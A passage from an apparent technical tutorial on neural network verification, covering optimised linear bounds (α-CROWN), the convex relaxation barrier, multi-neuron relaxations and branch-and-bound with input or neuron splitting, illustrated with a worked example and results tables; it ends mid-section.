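After each step, the method moves any slope that has left [0, 1] back to the nearest end. It can stop at any time and still have a valid bound.

The example has only one slope to choose, α. The bound is −0.4 + α up to α = 1/4 and 0.6 − 3α after that, so gradient ascent moves up from CROWN's choice of 0 and settles around 1/4, where the bound is −0.15. At that slope the terms in s cancel, as the inputs did in the network of Bunel and colleagues. A slope of 1/4 gives a better bound than 0 even though it leaves a larger area between the lower line and the ReLU (1.5 compared with 0.5), because the best line for a neuron depends on how the rest of the network uses its output.

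The linear program also gave −0.15, as expected. Salman and colleagues showed that the slopes correspond to the linear program's dual variables, the weights a solver puts on the constraints to prove that no lower value is possible. With the same intermediate bounds, the best slopes therefore give exactly the linear program's bound.

α-CROWN can even beat the linear program if the intermediate bounds have room to improve. They too depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so α-CROWN can tighten them while it improves the final bound. A linear program has to treat l and u as constants, because the problem stops being linear if they are variables. In a run that Xu and colleagues plot, the linear program starts well ahead of CROWN, but α-CROWN soon overtakes it. When they rebuilt the linear program with α-CROWN's intermediate bounds, it was slightly ahead again. There is nothing to gain this way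 in our example, since the limits at step 1 are exact and a₂ is already stable.

The speed of these bounds matters at least as much as their tightness. Xu and colleagues compared their verifier with an earlier one that solved linear programs, using the same basic rule for choosing splits in both. On a deep image classifier, the average time per property fell from 2,855 to 82 seconds, and the share of properties that timed out fell from 54.0% to 1.6%. On the easiest problems for a smaller network, their verifier examined more than four times as many subproblems (2,589 against 585) but took 12 seconds instead of 523. Much of this speedup depends on a GPU, which can bound hundreds of subproblems at once. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still describes linear bounds of this kind as the basis of state-of-the-art verification.

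### The limit on relaxing each neuron separately

Optimising the slopes cannot raise the example's lower bound above −0.15. The triangle is the smallest convex set containing the graph of a single ReLU, so no method that gives each neuron its own convex relaxation can produce a tighter bound than the linear program built from triangles. Salman and colleagues call this the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that the same limit applies to a family of methods that had seemed to avoid it by working with the dual of the unrelaxed problem.

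α-CROWN doesn't break this limit when it beats a linear program. It beats a program with poor intermediate bounds. The limit itself is what we get if we also use linear programs to compute the intermediate bounds, two for every neuron.

Salman and colleagues computed this best possible bound for a range of networks, using more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The results below are for MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The second column shows the share of test images that an exact solver proved could be misclassified after a perturbation within the limit. The other columns show the share that each method failed to certify.

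| Training and perturbation limit | Proved to fail | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Best linear program | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ε = 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Against attacks, ε = 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For certification, ε = 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the network with ordinary training, the best linear program certified about 9% more of the images than the fast method, and the exact solver certified another 13%. So the barrier matters in practice, at least on these small networks. It matters much less for the network trained to be easy to certify, where even the fast bounds come within 4 percentage points of the exact answer.

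A verifier can get past the barrier either by splitting neurons, which then no longer need the triangle relaxation, or by using a tighter relaxation.

### Relaxing several neurons together

In the example, the triangles allow a₁ = 0.75 and b₁ = 0 at the same time. The real neurons satisfy

$$a_1-b_1\le 0.5$$

for every s, as the last section's calculation of the worst x₁ showed. If we add this one inequality to the linear program, it gives F ≥ 1.6 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.1. That is the true minimum, and it proves the property without a split.

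A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities like this one for groups of neurons in the same layer. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, found a way to use them without an LP solver. Suppose g ≤ 0 is an inequality that the real network always satisfies. For any multiplier γ ≥ 0, the margin is then at least the margin plus γg, because γg is never positive. The verifier can add this term before it substitutes backward, and optimise γ by gradient ascent together with the slopes. In the example g is a₁ − b₁ − 0.5, and with γ = 1 both neurons cancel:

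$$F\ge (x_2-a_1+b_1-1)+(a_1-b_1-0.5)=x_2-1.5\ge 0.1.$$

(Verifiers use the same device to enforce splits.)

Good inequalities are hard to find. Here we could find one easily because both neurons depend on a single number, but a layer with hundreds of unstable neurons has a huge number of possible groups. Ferrari and colleagues argue that the search is worthwhile mainly on larger networks that were not trained for easy certification, where each split achieves less. They report gains of up to 28% in certified accuracy on such networks.

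*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it relaxes the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The relaxation can then use the range of every input to the neuron, while a triangle uses only the range of their weighted sum. The paper's fast propagation algorithm outperformed the best possible method within the barrier. This relaxation would not help with our example, because a₁ and b₁ each have only one input, and the triangle is already the smallest possible convex relaxation for such neurons.

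Bounds over l₂ balls are also loose because ordinary bound propagation uses the shape of the ball only in the final step. It relaxes the neurons as if their ranges formed a box, which has corners well outside the ball. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) corrects the offset of the linear bound to account for this. In its example, −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on the unit disc, the box relaxation is −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1, which has a minimum of about −1.71 on the disc. SDP-CROWN replaces the offset of 1 with about 0.71, which gives −1.41, the true minimum. In n dimensions, the offset can shrink by a factor of up to √n. This could matter for recurrent networks, since several published experiments perturb each time step within an l₂ ball.

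### Activation functions other than ReLU

Optimising slopes is easy for ReLU because any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a sound lower bound. The absolute value is just as easy, with slopes from −1 to 1, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes. For smooth functions, researchers have had to derive a family of sound lines by hand for each function.

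Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, automate this. Their method, SLiR, picks a slope μ and then shifts the line up just far enough to lie above the function f everywhere on [l, u]. The required offset is

$$\max_{z\in[l,u]}\bigl(f(z)-\mu z\bigr),$$

and the minimum gives the offset for a lower line. Every slope therefore comes with a sound line, and gradient ascent can search over slopes freely. For functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, a formula gives the few points where the maximum can occur. For other functions, SLiR encloses f between two piecewise linear functions before the optimisation starts and uses those in its place. This requires only a limit on how steep f can be.

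Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN on image classifiers, using 100 images per network and no splitting. On an MNIST network with GELU, an activation that many language models use, α-CROWN verified 70 images and SLiR verified 75. An attack failed on 92, the most that any sound method could verify. With the activation LiSHT, z·tanh(z), for which α-CROWN combines relaxations of simpler functions, α-CROWN verified 9 images and SLiR verified 86. On a larger CIFAR-10 network with LiSHT, neither method verified any images, although the attack failed on 56. For tanh and the sigmoid, where α-CROWN already has hand-designed relaxations, the two methods' counts differed by at most one image, and SLiR took longer.

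SLiR seems most useful when a network contains a function for which nobody has designed a good relaxation. It still relaxes each neuron separately, so the convex relaxation barrier applies to it too.

### Which bound to compute first

It makes sense to begin with an attack, because a counterexample settles the question. If the attack fails, the lowest margin it found is still useful as an upper limit on the true minimum. The next step is to compute bounds with intervals and with CROWN at its default slopes, and to keep the higher bound. Both methods take little compute, and either can give the better result (in the example, a slope of 1 would have given −2.4, much worse than intervals). If the higher bound is not positive, the slopes can then be optimised. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) follows the same order,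 splitting only if an initial round of linear bounds has failed.

The linear bound also gives an input to test, the one that minimises it. For CROWN with slope 0, this is s = 1 and x₂ = 1.6, where the real margin is 0.6. The linear program gives s = 0.5 and x₂ = 1.6, where the real margin is 0.1. The true minimum therefore lies between −0.15 and 0.1.

A wide gap between the lower bound and the best attack means that one of the two is weak. To find out whether the bound is to blame, and which part of it, we can change one thing at a time:

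- Solve the linear program once with the current intermediate bounds. If its bound is clearly higher, the slopes need more optimisation.
- Tighten the intermediate bounds of one layer or time step with a more expensive method. If the final bound rises noticeably, the intermediate bounds are the bottleneck.
- If neither helps, the separate relaxations are probably the problem, and the choice is between multi-neuron inequalities and splitting.

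Tightening every intermediate bound is practical once, at the root, but rarely on every subproblem. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) finds that recomputing all of them during the search takes far more time than the tighter relaxations save. Bunel and colleagues found that updating the bounds of a few layers is sometimes enough.

It also helps to compare each neuron's value in the linear program's solution with its value when the network runs on the same input. The relaxation is loosest at the neurons where the two values differ most, but a large difference matters only if the neuron strongly affects the margin. In the example, a₁ is the only hidden unit at step 1 that differs, with a value of 0.75 in the linear program and 0.5 in the network.

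## Running the branch-and-bound search

In the worked example, no method that relaxes each neuron separately can prove the property without splitting. But even interval arithmetic, which gives only −0.4 at the root, can prove it with enough splits.

### The algorithm

Bunel and colleagues wrote their 2018 algorithm for splitting the input region and restated it in 2020 for subproblems of any kind. The general form finds the minimum margin, not just its sign. It keeps a list of open subproblems, each with a lower bound on its minimum. It also keeps two numbers for the whole problem. U is the lowest margin found so far at an actual input, and L is a lower bound on the margin.

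At the start, the list holds only the root problem, U is +∞ and L is −∞. The algorithm repeats these steps while U − L is larger than a chosen tolerance:

1. Pick a subproblem and take it off the list.
2. Split it into smaller subproblems that together cover it.
3. Find an upper bound on the minimum of each new subproblem. The margin at any allowed input will do.
4. Compute a lower bound on the same minimum with a relaxation.
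5. If the upper bound is below U, lower U to match. Then delete every listed subproblem whose lower bound is above the new U, since it cannot contain the overall minimum.
6. If the new subproblem's own lower bound is below U, add it to the list. Otherwise discard it.
7. When all the new subproblems have been through steps 3 to 6, set L to the smallest lower bound on the list.

When the search ends, U is within the tolerance of the true minimum. A working verifier needs a search strategy (step 1), a branching rule (step 2) and bounding methods (steps 3 and 4). For step 3, Bunel and colleagues either sample random inputs from the subproblem or run the network on the input that minimises the relaxation. A gradient attack also works.

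### When only the sign matters

For verification, we can start U at 0 instead of +∞. The algorithm then discards any subproblem whose lower bound is above zero. It stops with a counterexample as soon as it finds an input with a negative margin, and if the list becomes empty, the property is proved. (If a margin of exactly zero also counts as a failure, a subproblem with a bound of exactly zero has to stay on the list.)

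We can also replace the lower-bound computation with a feasibility check. We add to the relaxation the constraint that the output is at most zero, then use a solver to check whether any point satisfies all the constraints. If none does, the subproblem contains no counterexample.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives a shorter version of this loop, but its upper bound is on the *largest* margin in a box, so its pseudocode reports a violation only when every input in the box fails. With the upper bound in step 3, one failing input is enough, so the search can end much earlier.

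### The worked example by bisection

We now prove F > 0 using interval bounds, always taking the oldest open box and cutting the range of the step-1 input s in half. If s lies between l and u, and x₂ is at least 1.6, interval arithmetic gives

$$F\;\ge\;0.6-\max(0,u)+\max(0,2l-1).$$

| Range of s | Lower bound on F | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | −0.4 | cut at 0 |
| [−1, 0] | 0.6 | proved |
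| [0, 1] | −0.4 | cut at 0.5 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.1 | proved |
| [0.5, 1] | −0.4 | cut at 0.75 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | −0.15 | cut at 0.625 |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.1 | proved |
| [0.5, 0.625] | −0.025 | cut at 0.5625 |
| [0.625, 0.75] | 0.1 | proved |
| [0.5, 0.5625] | 0.0375 | proved |
| [0.5625, 0.625] | 0.1 | proved |

After five splits, six proved boxes cover the whole region. The weakest of their bounds is 0.0375, so F is at least 0.0375 everywhere.

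The search splits most often just above s = 0.5, where the margin is lowest. In any box between 0.5 and 1, the interval bound is too low by exactly the width of the box, because it uses the value of a₁ at the right-hand end and the value of b₁ at the left. The true minimum at s = 0.5 is 0.1, so the box that starts there must be narrower than 0.1, and repeated halving first achieves this at a width of 0.0625. If the output subtracted 1.09 instead of 1, the true minimum would be 0.01 and the same procedure would need eight splits.

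Cutting this range at 0.5, 0.59 and 0.77 would be better than halving, since it would give four boxes, all with positive bounds. But to choose these cuts in advance, we would have to know where the margin is low.

We never cut x₂ because F rises with x₂ throughout the region, so the worst value of x₂ is always 1.6. If we cut x₂, the half containing 1.6 would keep the same bound. Always cutting the widest range, with ties going to s, would take nine splits here, four of them on x₂.

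### Which subproblem to take next

If a property is true, the verifier has to close every subproblem. The order in which it processes them affects memory use but not the number of subproblems, as long as its bounds and cuts don't depend on that order. Depth-first search, which follows one branch to the end before returning to the others, stores few subproblems at a time. Taking the oldest subproblem first can leave a whole level of the tree in memory.

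If the property is false, the order matters much more, because the search ends at the first counterexample. In their experiments, Bunel and colleagues always took the subproblem with the lowest lower bound. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022) do the same in *ReachLipBnB*, reasoning that such a box is more likely to contain the minimum. Splitting this subproblem is also the only choice that can raise L. But its bound may be low only because it is loose, so a low bound is weak evidence that the subproblem contains a counterexample.

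More recent methods directly estimate where counterexamples are likely to be. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) visits subproblems in order of how likely they are to contain one. If there is none, the verifier still visits the same subproblems, just in a different order, so it loses little time. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, to adapt the order as results come in. The exact order matters less for verifiers that run on GPUs, because they pick a whole batch of subproblems at once.

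### Splitting the input or splitting a neuron

Splitting an unstable ReLU with pre-activation z and output y creates the cases

$$z\le 0,\; y=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad z\ge 0,\; y=z.$$

Input splits are simpler to carry out than neuron splits. Each half is a nonempty box that any bounding method can handle, and the smaller box tightens the bounds in every layer. A neuron split removes the relaxation error of one neuron, which tightens the bounds in later layers. To tighten the bounds in earlier layers as well, the verifier has to work out what the new constraint on z implies for them. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) notes that linear programs can easily include such constraints, though they are slower than bound propagation. The constraints from neuron splits may also contradict each other, in which case the subproblem is empty and the verifier can discard it.

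The drawback of input splits is the number of inputs. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, prove that input splitting makes interval bounds as accurate as we like. If we cut the range of each of d inputs into N equal parts, the computed output range is too wide by at most

$$\frac{2Lw}{N},$$

where w is the width of the original region and L limits how fast the interval bounds widen as a box gets wider. The error falls in proportion to 1/N, but covering the region takes Nᵈ boxes. Halving every range gives 32 boxes for a network with five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. A search doesn't cut every range equally, so it may need far fewer boxes, but each cut still affects only one pixel out of 784. A single hidden neuron may depend on all of them. Sequences have the same problem, since an all-step perturbation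 multiplies the number of inputs by the number of time steps.

Input splitting and neuron splitting also differ in when they guarantee an answer. According to *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), input splitting works with any of the common activation functions, whereas neuron splitting gives a complete verifier only for piecewise linear ones. Splitting a tanh or sigmoid neuron improves the bound but leaves two curved pieces, which still need relaxing. Boetius and colleagues describe the method we used in the example (oldest box first, interval bounds, bisection) as complete, but it may never finish if the true minimum is exactly zero. The lower bounds can then approach zero forever without reaching it, and tests may keep missing the one input that attains the minimum. Neuron splitting doesn't have this problem, at least in exact arithmetic.

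### Why neuron splitting always ends

If a network has n unstable ReLUs and the verifier never splits the same one twice along a branch, each branch has at most n splits. Every split creates two cases, so the finished tree has at most 2ⁿ fully split cases and 2ⁿ − 1 splits.

In a fully split case, every ReLU equation has become either y = 0 with z ≤ 0 or y = z with z ≥ 0. The layers between them were linear already, and if the input region is a box, its limits are linear too. Minimising the margin is therefore a linear program, as Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, pointed out for the verifier Planet. A solver can do one of three things with it:

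- show that no input satisfies the constraints, so the case is empty;
- find a positive minimum, which proves the property for this case;
- find a minimum of zero or less, at an input that satisfies every ReLU equation exactly and is therefore a real counterexample.

The verifier will thus always reach an answer, given enough time. (This assumes that max-pooling units in the margin have been rewritten as ReLUs. For an l₂ ball, the input constraint is quadratic, so the last step needs a solver that accepts convex quadratic constraints.)

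Our example has two unstable neurons, a₁ and b₁, and so at most four cases. One is empty, because a₁ can be inactive only if s ≤ 0 and b₁ can be active only if s ≥ 0.5. The other three are:

| Range of s | F in this case | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| s ≤ 0 | x₂ − 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 ≤ s ≤ 0.5 | x₂ − s − 1 | 0.1 |
| s ≥ 0.5 | x₂ + s − 2 | 0.1 |

The argument depends on solving each final case exactly. The last case is now linear, but interval arithmetic still gives −0.4 because it doesn't account for a₁ and b₁ both depending on s. Splitting neurons and then bounding the cases with intervals would never prove this property.

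### Four earlier verifiers as branch and bound

Reluplex and Planet came from work on satisfiability solvers, which search for values that make a set of logical constraints true. ReluVal and Neurify, both from a group at Columbia University, came from interval analysis. All four fit the algorithm of Bunel and colleagues:

| Verifier | Next subproblem | Branching rule | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
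| Reluplex | order of the satisfiability search, with backtracking | a ReLU that has needed repair too often | linear program with the flat limit y ≤ u |
| Planet | order of the satisfiability search, with backtracking | the ReLU or max-pooling choice the solver reaches next | linear program with triangles |
| ReluVal | no priority; boxes run in parallel | halve the input with the most influence on the output | symbolic intervals |
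| Neurify | depth-first | the unstable ReLU with the largest output gradient | linear relaxation and a linear program |

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) is designed to avoid splitting where possible. It extends the simplex method for linear programs so that variables can temporarily violate ReLU equations as well as bounds. The algorithm assigns a value to every variable, repairs the linear constraints, and then repairs a ReLU whose input and output don't match. Each repair may break something else, so the process could go on forever. To prevent this, the algorithm counts the repairs and splits a ReLU once the count reaches five. If it repairs everything, the assignment is a counterexample, so the repairs serve as the upper-bound search.

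Planet uses a satisfiability solver to decide, one neuron at a time, whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Before each new decision, a linear program checks whether the decisions so far can all hold together. According to Bunel and colleagues, Planet returns a counterexample only after fixing every neuron and has no way of guessing one earlier.

ReluVal splits the input region. It bounds each neuron with linear formulas in the inputs and switches to numerical bounds when a neuron is unstable. For each input, it multiplies the width of the range by the largest gradient the output could have with respect to that input, then cuts the input with the largest product. It tests the midpoint of each box for a counterexample. It also checks whether the output only rises or only falls as an input increases over the whole box. If so, it needs to consider only that input's two end values, which is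 why it would never cut x₂ in our example.

*Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) then introduced Neurify, which splits neurons. In each case, a linear program looks for an input that might violate the property, and Neurify runs the network on that input. If the violation isn't real, Neurify splits another neuron. These candidate inputs were useful for finding failures. On 60 false properties of MNIST networks, a gradient attack that was strong for its time, run from 20 random starting points, found only 47% of the counterexamples.

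Unlike the basic algorithm, Reluplex and Planet also work out which splits caused each contradiction they reach. If Reluplex has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth immediately. Planet stores the contradictory combination of splits as a rule, so it never tries the same combination elsewhere in the tree.

In practice, the search can need far fewer cases than the worst case of 2ⁿ. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which have 300 ReLUs each. For one property, Reluplex finished on 41 of 45 networks after about 1.5 million splits in total, or roughly 37,000 per network, compared with a worst case of 2³⁰⁰ cases. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. However, Reluplex timed out on the other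 four networks, and Wang and colleagues found that Neurify's running time grew exponentially with the depth of its search tree.

### Input and neuron splitting in experiments

In 2020 Bunel and colleagues compared these verifiers with several new ones on six benchmarks, giving each run one processor core and up to 20 GB of memory. BaBSB, their best input splitter, estimates how much splitting each input would raise the lower bound and splits the one with the largest estimated gain. BaBSR chooses which ReLU to split in a similar way, using a quickly computed score for each neuron. Another method, MIPplanet, gives the whole problem to a commercial mixed-integer solver, which runs its own branch and bound on the binary variables.

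| Benchmark | Properties | Networks | Time limit | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection | 500 | 6 inputs, 59 hidden units, max-pooling | 2 hours | most methods finished in about 10 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 188 | 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs | 2 hours | BaBSB |
| Reduced Robust MNIST | 1,200 | 784 inputs, 1,226 ReLUs | 1 hour | BaBSR, but MIPplanet on the hardest |
| Robust MNIST | 1,000 | 784 inputs, 4,804 ReLUs | 1 hour | BaBSR |
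| PCAMNIST | 27 | 5 to 784 inputs, 2 to 7 layers | 2 hours | BaBSR on easy properties, MIPplanet on hard ones |
| TwinStream | 81 | 5 to 25 inputs, 2 to 5 layers | 2 hours | MIPplanet |

On ACAS Xu, BaBSB settled 98.40% of the properties within one hour, while Reluplex settled 79.26% in two. Most of this difference came from careful choice of cuts and tight bounds, rather than from splitting inputs instead of neurons. A simpler input splitter that always cut the widest range did about as well as reluBaB, a simple neuron splitter with equally tight bounds. Choosing the cuts carefully reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of about ten. With its tight bounds, BaBSB needed far fewer subproblems than Reluplex or Planet, although it spent an average of 1.81 seconds on each, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet. The comparison of running times is not quite fair, because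 Reluplex and Planet used a slower linear-programming solver than the new methods.

The result was reversed on the MNIST networks, where neuron splitting won, but only in the form BaBSR uses. The researchers first tried properties that MIPplanet could solve within 100 seconds. BaBSB solved far fewer of them than MIPplanet, while BaBSR did better than MIPplanet. Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and reluBaB also split neurons, but none of them solved any of these properties in 100 seconds. reluBaB spent too much time computing tight intermediate bounds for every subproblem, although this had helped on the small networks.

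Input splitting can do badly even when a network has few inputs, as TwinStream shows. Each TwinStream network subtracts the outputs of two identical copies of a random network, then adds a positive constant. The output always equals that constant, but a verifier that relaxes neurons separately can't account for the cancellation. The input splitters came last, even though no network had more than 25 inputs. A likely reason is that the margin is equally low everywhere. In our example, only boxes near s = 0.5 had to be small, whereas on TwinStream a verifier may have to split the whole region into small boxes.

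On PCAMNIST, where the researchers varied one feature of the network at a time, properties with a small margin took much longer to check than properties that were true or false by a wide margin. More inputs and wider layers also slowed verification. The trends were similar for almost every method, which suggests that some properties are hard for any verifier of this kind. However, each trend is based on only a handful of networks.

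The time spent on linear programs limited all of these methods. On the larger MNIST network, one linear program took more than 5 seconds, so a one-hour run could bound at most about 700 subproblems. On the reduced network, each linear program took only 0.17 seconds, which allows about 21,000 subproblems in an hour. BaBSR lost its lead on the hardest properties of the reduced network, and the researchers suspected that its scores became less reliable after many splits.

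## Choosing which neuron to split and tightening each subproblem

The worked example has two unstable neurons, so the verifier can split either one first. Splitting a₁ proves the property immediately, but splitting b₁ can gain nothing, depending on how the verifier uses the new constraint. In a trained network with thousands of unstable neurons, a useless split leaves the verifier with two subproblems as hard as the one it split.

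### Both splits of the worked example

The lowest value of x₂ is 1.6, so every bound here starts from

$$F\ge 0.6-a_1+b_1,\qquad a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(s),\quad b_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2s-1),\quad -1\le s\le 1.$$

Without a split, the best bound that relaxes each neuron separately was −0.15.

Suppose we split a₁. In the inactive case a₁ is 0, and b₁ is never negative, so F ≥ 0.6. In the active case a₁ equals s, and b₁ still has its lower line α(2s − 1):

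$$F\ge 0.6-s+\alpha(2s-1)=0.6-\alpha+(2\alpha-1)s.$$

At α = 1/2 the terms in s cancel and the bound is 0.1. The bounds in both cases are now positive, so one split proves the property. The slope has to be optimised because CROWN's default slope of 0 gives a bound of only −0.4. Recomputing the limits of b₁ for s ≥ 0 first doesn't help, because CROWN's rule then switches the slope to 1, which also gives −0.4.

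Now suppose we split b₁ instead and keep the old limits for a₁, so that a₁ ≤ (s + 1)/2. The two cases give

$$F\ge 0.1-\tfrac12 s\quad(b_1\text{ inactive}),\qquad F\ge 1.5s-0.9\quad(b_1\text{ active}).$$

Over the whole range of s, the minima are −0.4 and −2.4, both worse than before the split. The −2.4 occurs at s = −1, where b₁ cannot be active. The bound uses the formula for an active neuron but ignores the constraint 2s − 1 ≥ 0 that makes it active. Enforcing the constraint in each case raises both minima to −0.15, which is no better than the root bound. The remaining error comes from a₁, whose limits also depend on the split. Tightening those limits raises both minima to 0.1.

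| Split | Inactive case | Active case |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, with the slope of b₁ optimised | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| b₁, constraint ignored | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| b₁, constraint enforced, old limits for a₁ | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| b₁, constraint enforced, new limits for a₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### BaBSR's score

The most reliable way to choose a neuron is to try splitting each unstable one, bound both cases, and keep the split whose weaker bound is highest. Integer programmers call this strong branching. It takes two bound computations per unstable neuron at every step of the search, which is far too many for a large network.

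BaBSR replaces these trials with a score that Bunel and colleagues compute for all neurons in a single backward pass. They start from a bound by Wong and Kolter that uses the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin. Let A be the coefficient that the backward pass gives a neuron's output, b the neuron's bias, and r = u/(u − l) the slope of both lines. Let h = u|l|/(u − l) be the height of the upper line at zero. While the neuron is unstable, it contributes rAb to the constant term of the bound, minus h|A| if A is negative. An inactive neuron contributes 0, and an active one contributes Ab. The estimated gains from fixing it are therefore

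$$G_{\text{off}}=-rAb+h\max(0,-A),\qquad G_{\text{on}}=(1-r)Ab+h\max(0,-A),$$

and the score is |min(G_off, G_on)|.

This ignores how fixing a neuron changes the coefficients in every earlier layer, because tracking those changes would take another backward pass per neuron. Bunel and colleagues found that the terms they kept usually dominate when the weights in each layer have similar sizes.

In the example, a₁ has A = −1, b = 0 and h = 1/2, so both estimated gains are 0.5. For b₁, A = 1, b = −1 and r = 1/4, so the estimates are 0.25 for the inactive case and −0.75 for the active one. The scores are 0.5 for a₁ and 0.75 for b₁, so BaBSR picks b₁, the worse split. The −0.75 is an artefact of the terms left out of the estimate, since an extra constraint can never lower the true minimum. Taking the absolute value turns this negative estimate into a high score.

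Because the score can fail, Bunel and colleagues added two rules. When all the scores are close to zero, they choose a neuron another way, such as at random. They also avoid splitting in the sparsest convolutional layer until few useful splits remain in the other layers, because splits there often barely improved the overall bound.

### Filtered smart branching and learned scores

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, made two changes. First, they swapped a maximum for a minimum in their version of the score. With the signs used above, the new score is max(G_off, G_on), which gives 0.5 for a₁ and 0.25 for b₁ and so picks the right neuron. (They describe the change as favouring splits that help both cases. Algebraically, it scores a neuron by the case with the larger estimated gain, and the practical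 benefit may be that an estimated loss no longer counts as a gain.)

Second, they use the scores only to shortlist neurons. Filtered smart branching, or FSB, takes at most two candidates from each layer, one with the highest new score and one with the highest backup score, h·max(0, −A). It then bounds both cases of every candidate with a fast method and picks the candidate whose weaker case has the best bound. The number of trials therefore grows with the number of layers instead of the number of neurons. An unrolled recurrent network has at least one layer per time step, so its number of trials grows with the length of the sequence.

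In 2020, Lu and Kumar had instead trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. Its input is the structure of the network being verified, and the method falls back on BaBSR's score when the graph network's choice looks poor. The graph network must be trained before the first property can be verified, which takes a lot of computation.

De Palma and colleagues compared these rules on three CIFAR-10 image classifiers with 3,172 to 6,756 ReLUs, using the same bounding method for every rule. They tested 100 properties per network, with a time limit of one hour per property.

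| Branching rule | Base: time, subproblems, timeouts | Wide: time, subproblems, timeouts | Deep: time, subproblems, timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR's score | 823 s, 146,700, 20% | 524 s, 67,496, 11% | 234 s, 15,443, 4% |
| Modified score | 704 s, 125,989, 17% | 300 s, 38,477, 6% | 256 s, 13,573, 4% |
| Graph neural network | 634 s, 92,904, 14% | 275 s, 25,337, 6% | 88 s, 3,959, 1% |
| FSB | 546 s, 85,434, 12% | 247 s, 20,324, 6% | 32 s, 1,702, 0% |

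Most of the improvement on the Wide network comes from the modified score alone, but the trials matter much more on the Deep network. There, using the modified score alone slightly reduced the number of subproblems but took longer than using the original score. The modified score tended to choose neurons in early layers, and each such split forced the verifier to recompute more intermediate bounds. FSB, which needs no training, beat the learned rule on all three networks. The perturbation sizes were chosen to make all of these properties moderately hard for BaBSR, so the ratios may differ on other benchmarks.

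### Branching rules since 2025

FSB is still a strong baseline. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls it the best heuristic implemented in α,β-CROWN and treats it as a special case of lookahead, which means simulating some splits before committing to one. The verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, tries to reduce the total amount by which a candidate solution violates the ReLU equations. It splits the neuron with the largest estimated effect on that total, a measure called pseudo-impact.

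A trial split can also yield a fact that is useful for the rest of the search. In our example, making a₁ inactive forces b₁ to be inactive too, because 2s − 1 is negative whenever s is. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) pursues this idea.

*Learning to Split* (2025) continues the work on learned branching by using reinforcement learning to guide the choice of neuron, so training no longer has to rely on imitating strong branching. Its toy network shows how much one choice can matter. Splitting one neuron rules out the sought violation in one of the two cases, which closes that branch immediately. Splitting another only adds the constraint x₁ ≤ x₂ in one case and x₁ ≥ x₂ in the other, so the verifier has to keep splitting in both.

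*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) extends BaBSR's score to properties that compare two runs of a network, such as global robustness. Its verifier also bounds the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs, and the new score estimates how much splitting on that difference would tighten the bounds on the difference in outputs. For smooth activations such as tanh, the verifier must also choose the branching point, and Shi and colleagues address this choice in GenBaB.

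### Refreshing the intermediate bounds

After a split, the verifier can set the split neuron's l or u to zero and recompute the bounds of other neurons, some of which become stable without being split. BaBSR recomputes these bounds for all later layers after every split, using the tighter of interval arithmetic and Wong and Kolter's bound.

That wouldn't help if we split b₁ in the example, because a₁ is in the same layer. When b₁ is active, the verifier has to derive from 2s − 1 ≥ 0 that s is at least 0.5, and therefore that a₁ is active too. When b₁ is inactive, it has to derive that s is at most 0.5, which lowers the upper line of a₁ from (s + 1)/2 to (s + 1)/3. A linear program that includes the split does this automatically.

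For medium-sized convolutional networks, refreshing after a single split in the first layer can require thousands of bound computations. De Palma and colleagues measured the trade-off with FSB as the branching rule:

| Intermediate bounds | Base: time, subproblems | Wide: time, subproblems | Deep: time, subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 527 s, 94,959 | 246 s, 21,429 | 31 s, 1,704 |
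| CROWN and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 385 s, 56,824 | 248 s, 15,750 | 18 s, 490 |
| CROWN and Wong–Kolter, at the root only | 329 s, 97,219 | 230 s, 43,953 | 11 s, 534 |

Computing the better bounds once and never refreshing them was fastest on all three networks, although it nearly tripled the number of subproblems on the Wide network. These verifiers also pass splits on in other ways, so the result doesn't mean that a verifier can ignore splits.

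### A multiplier for each split

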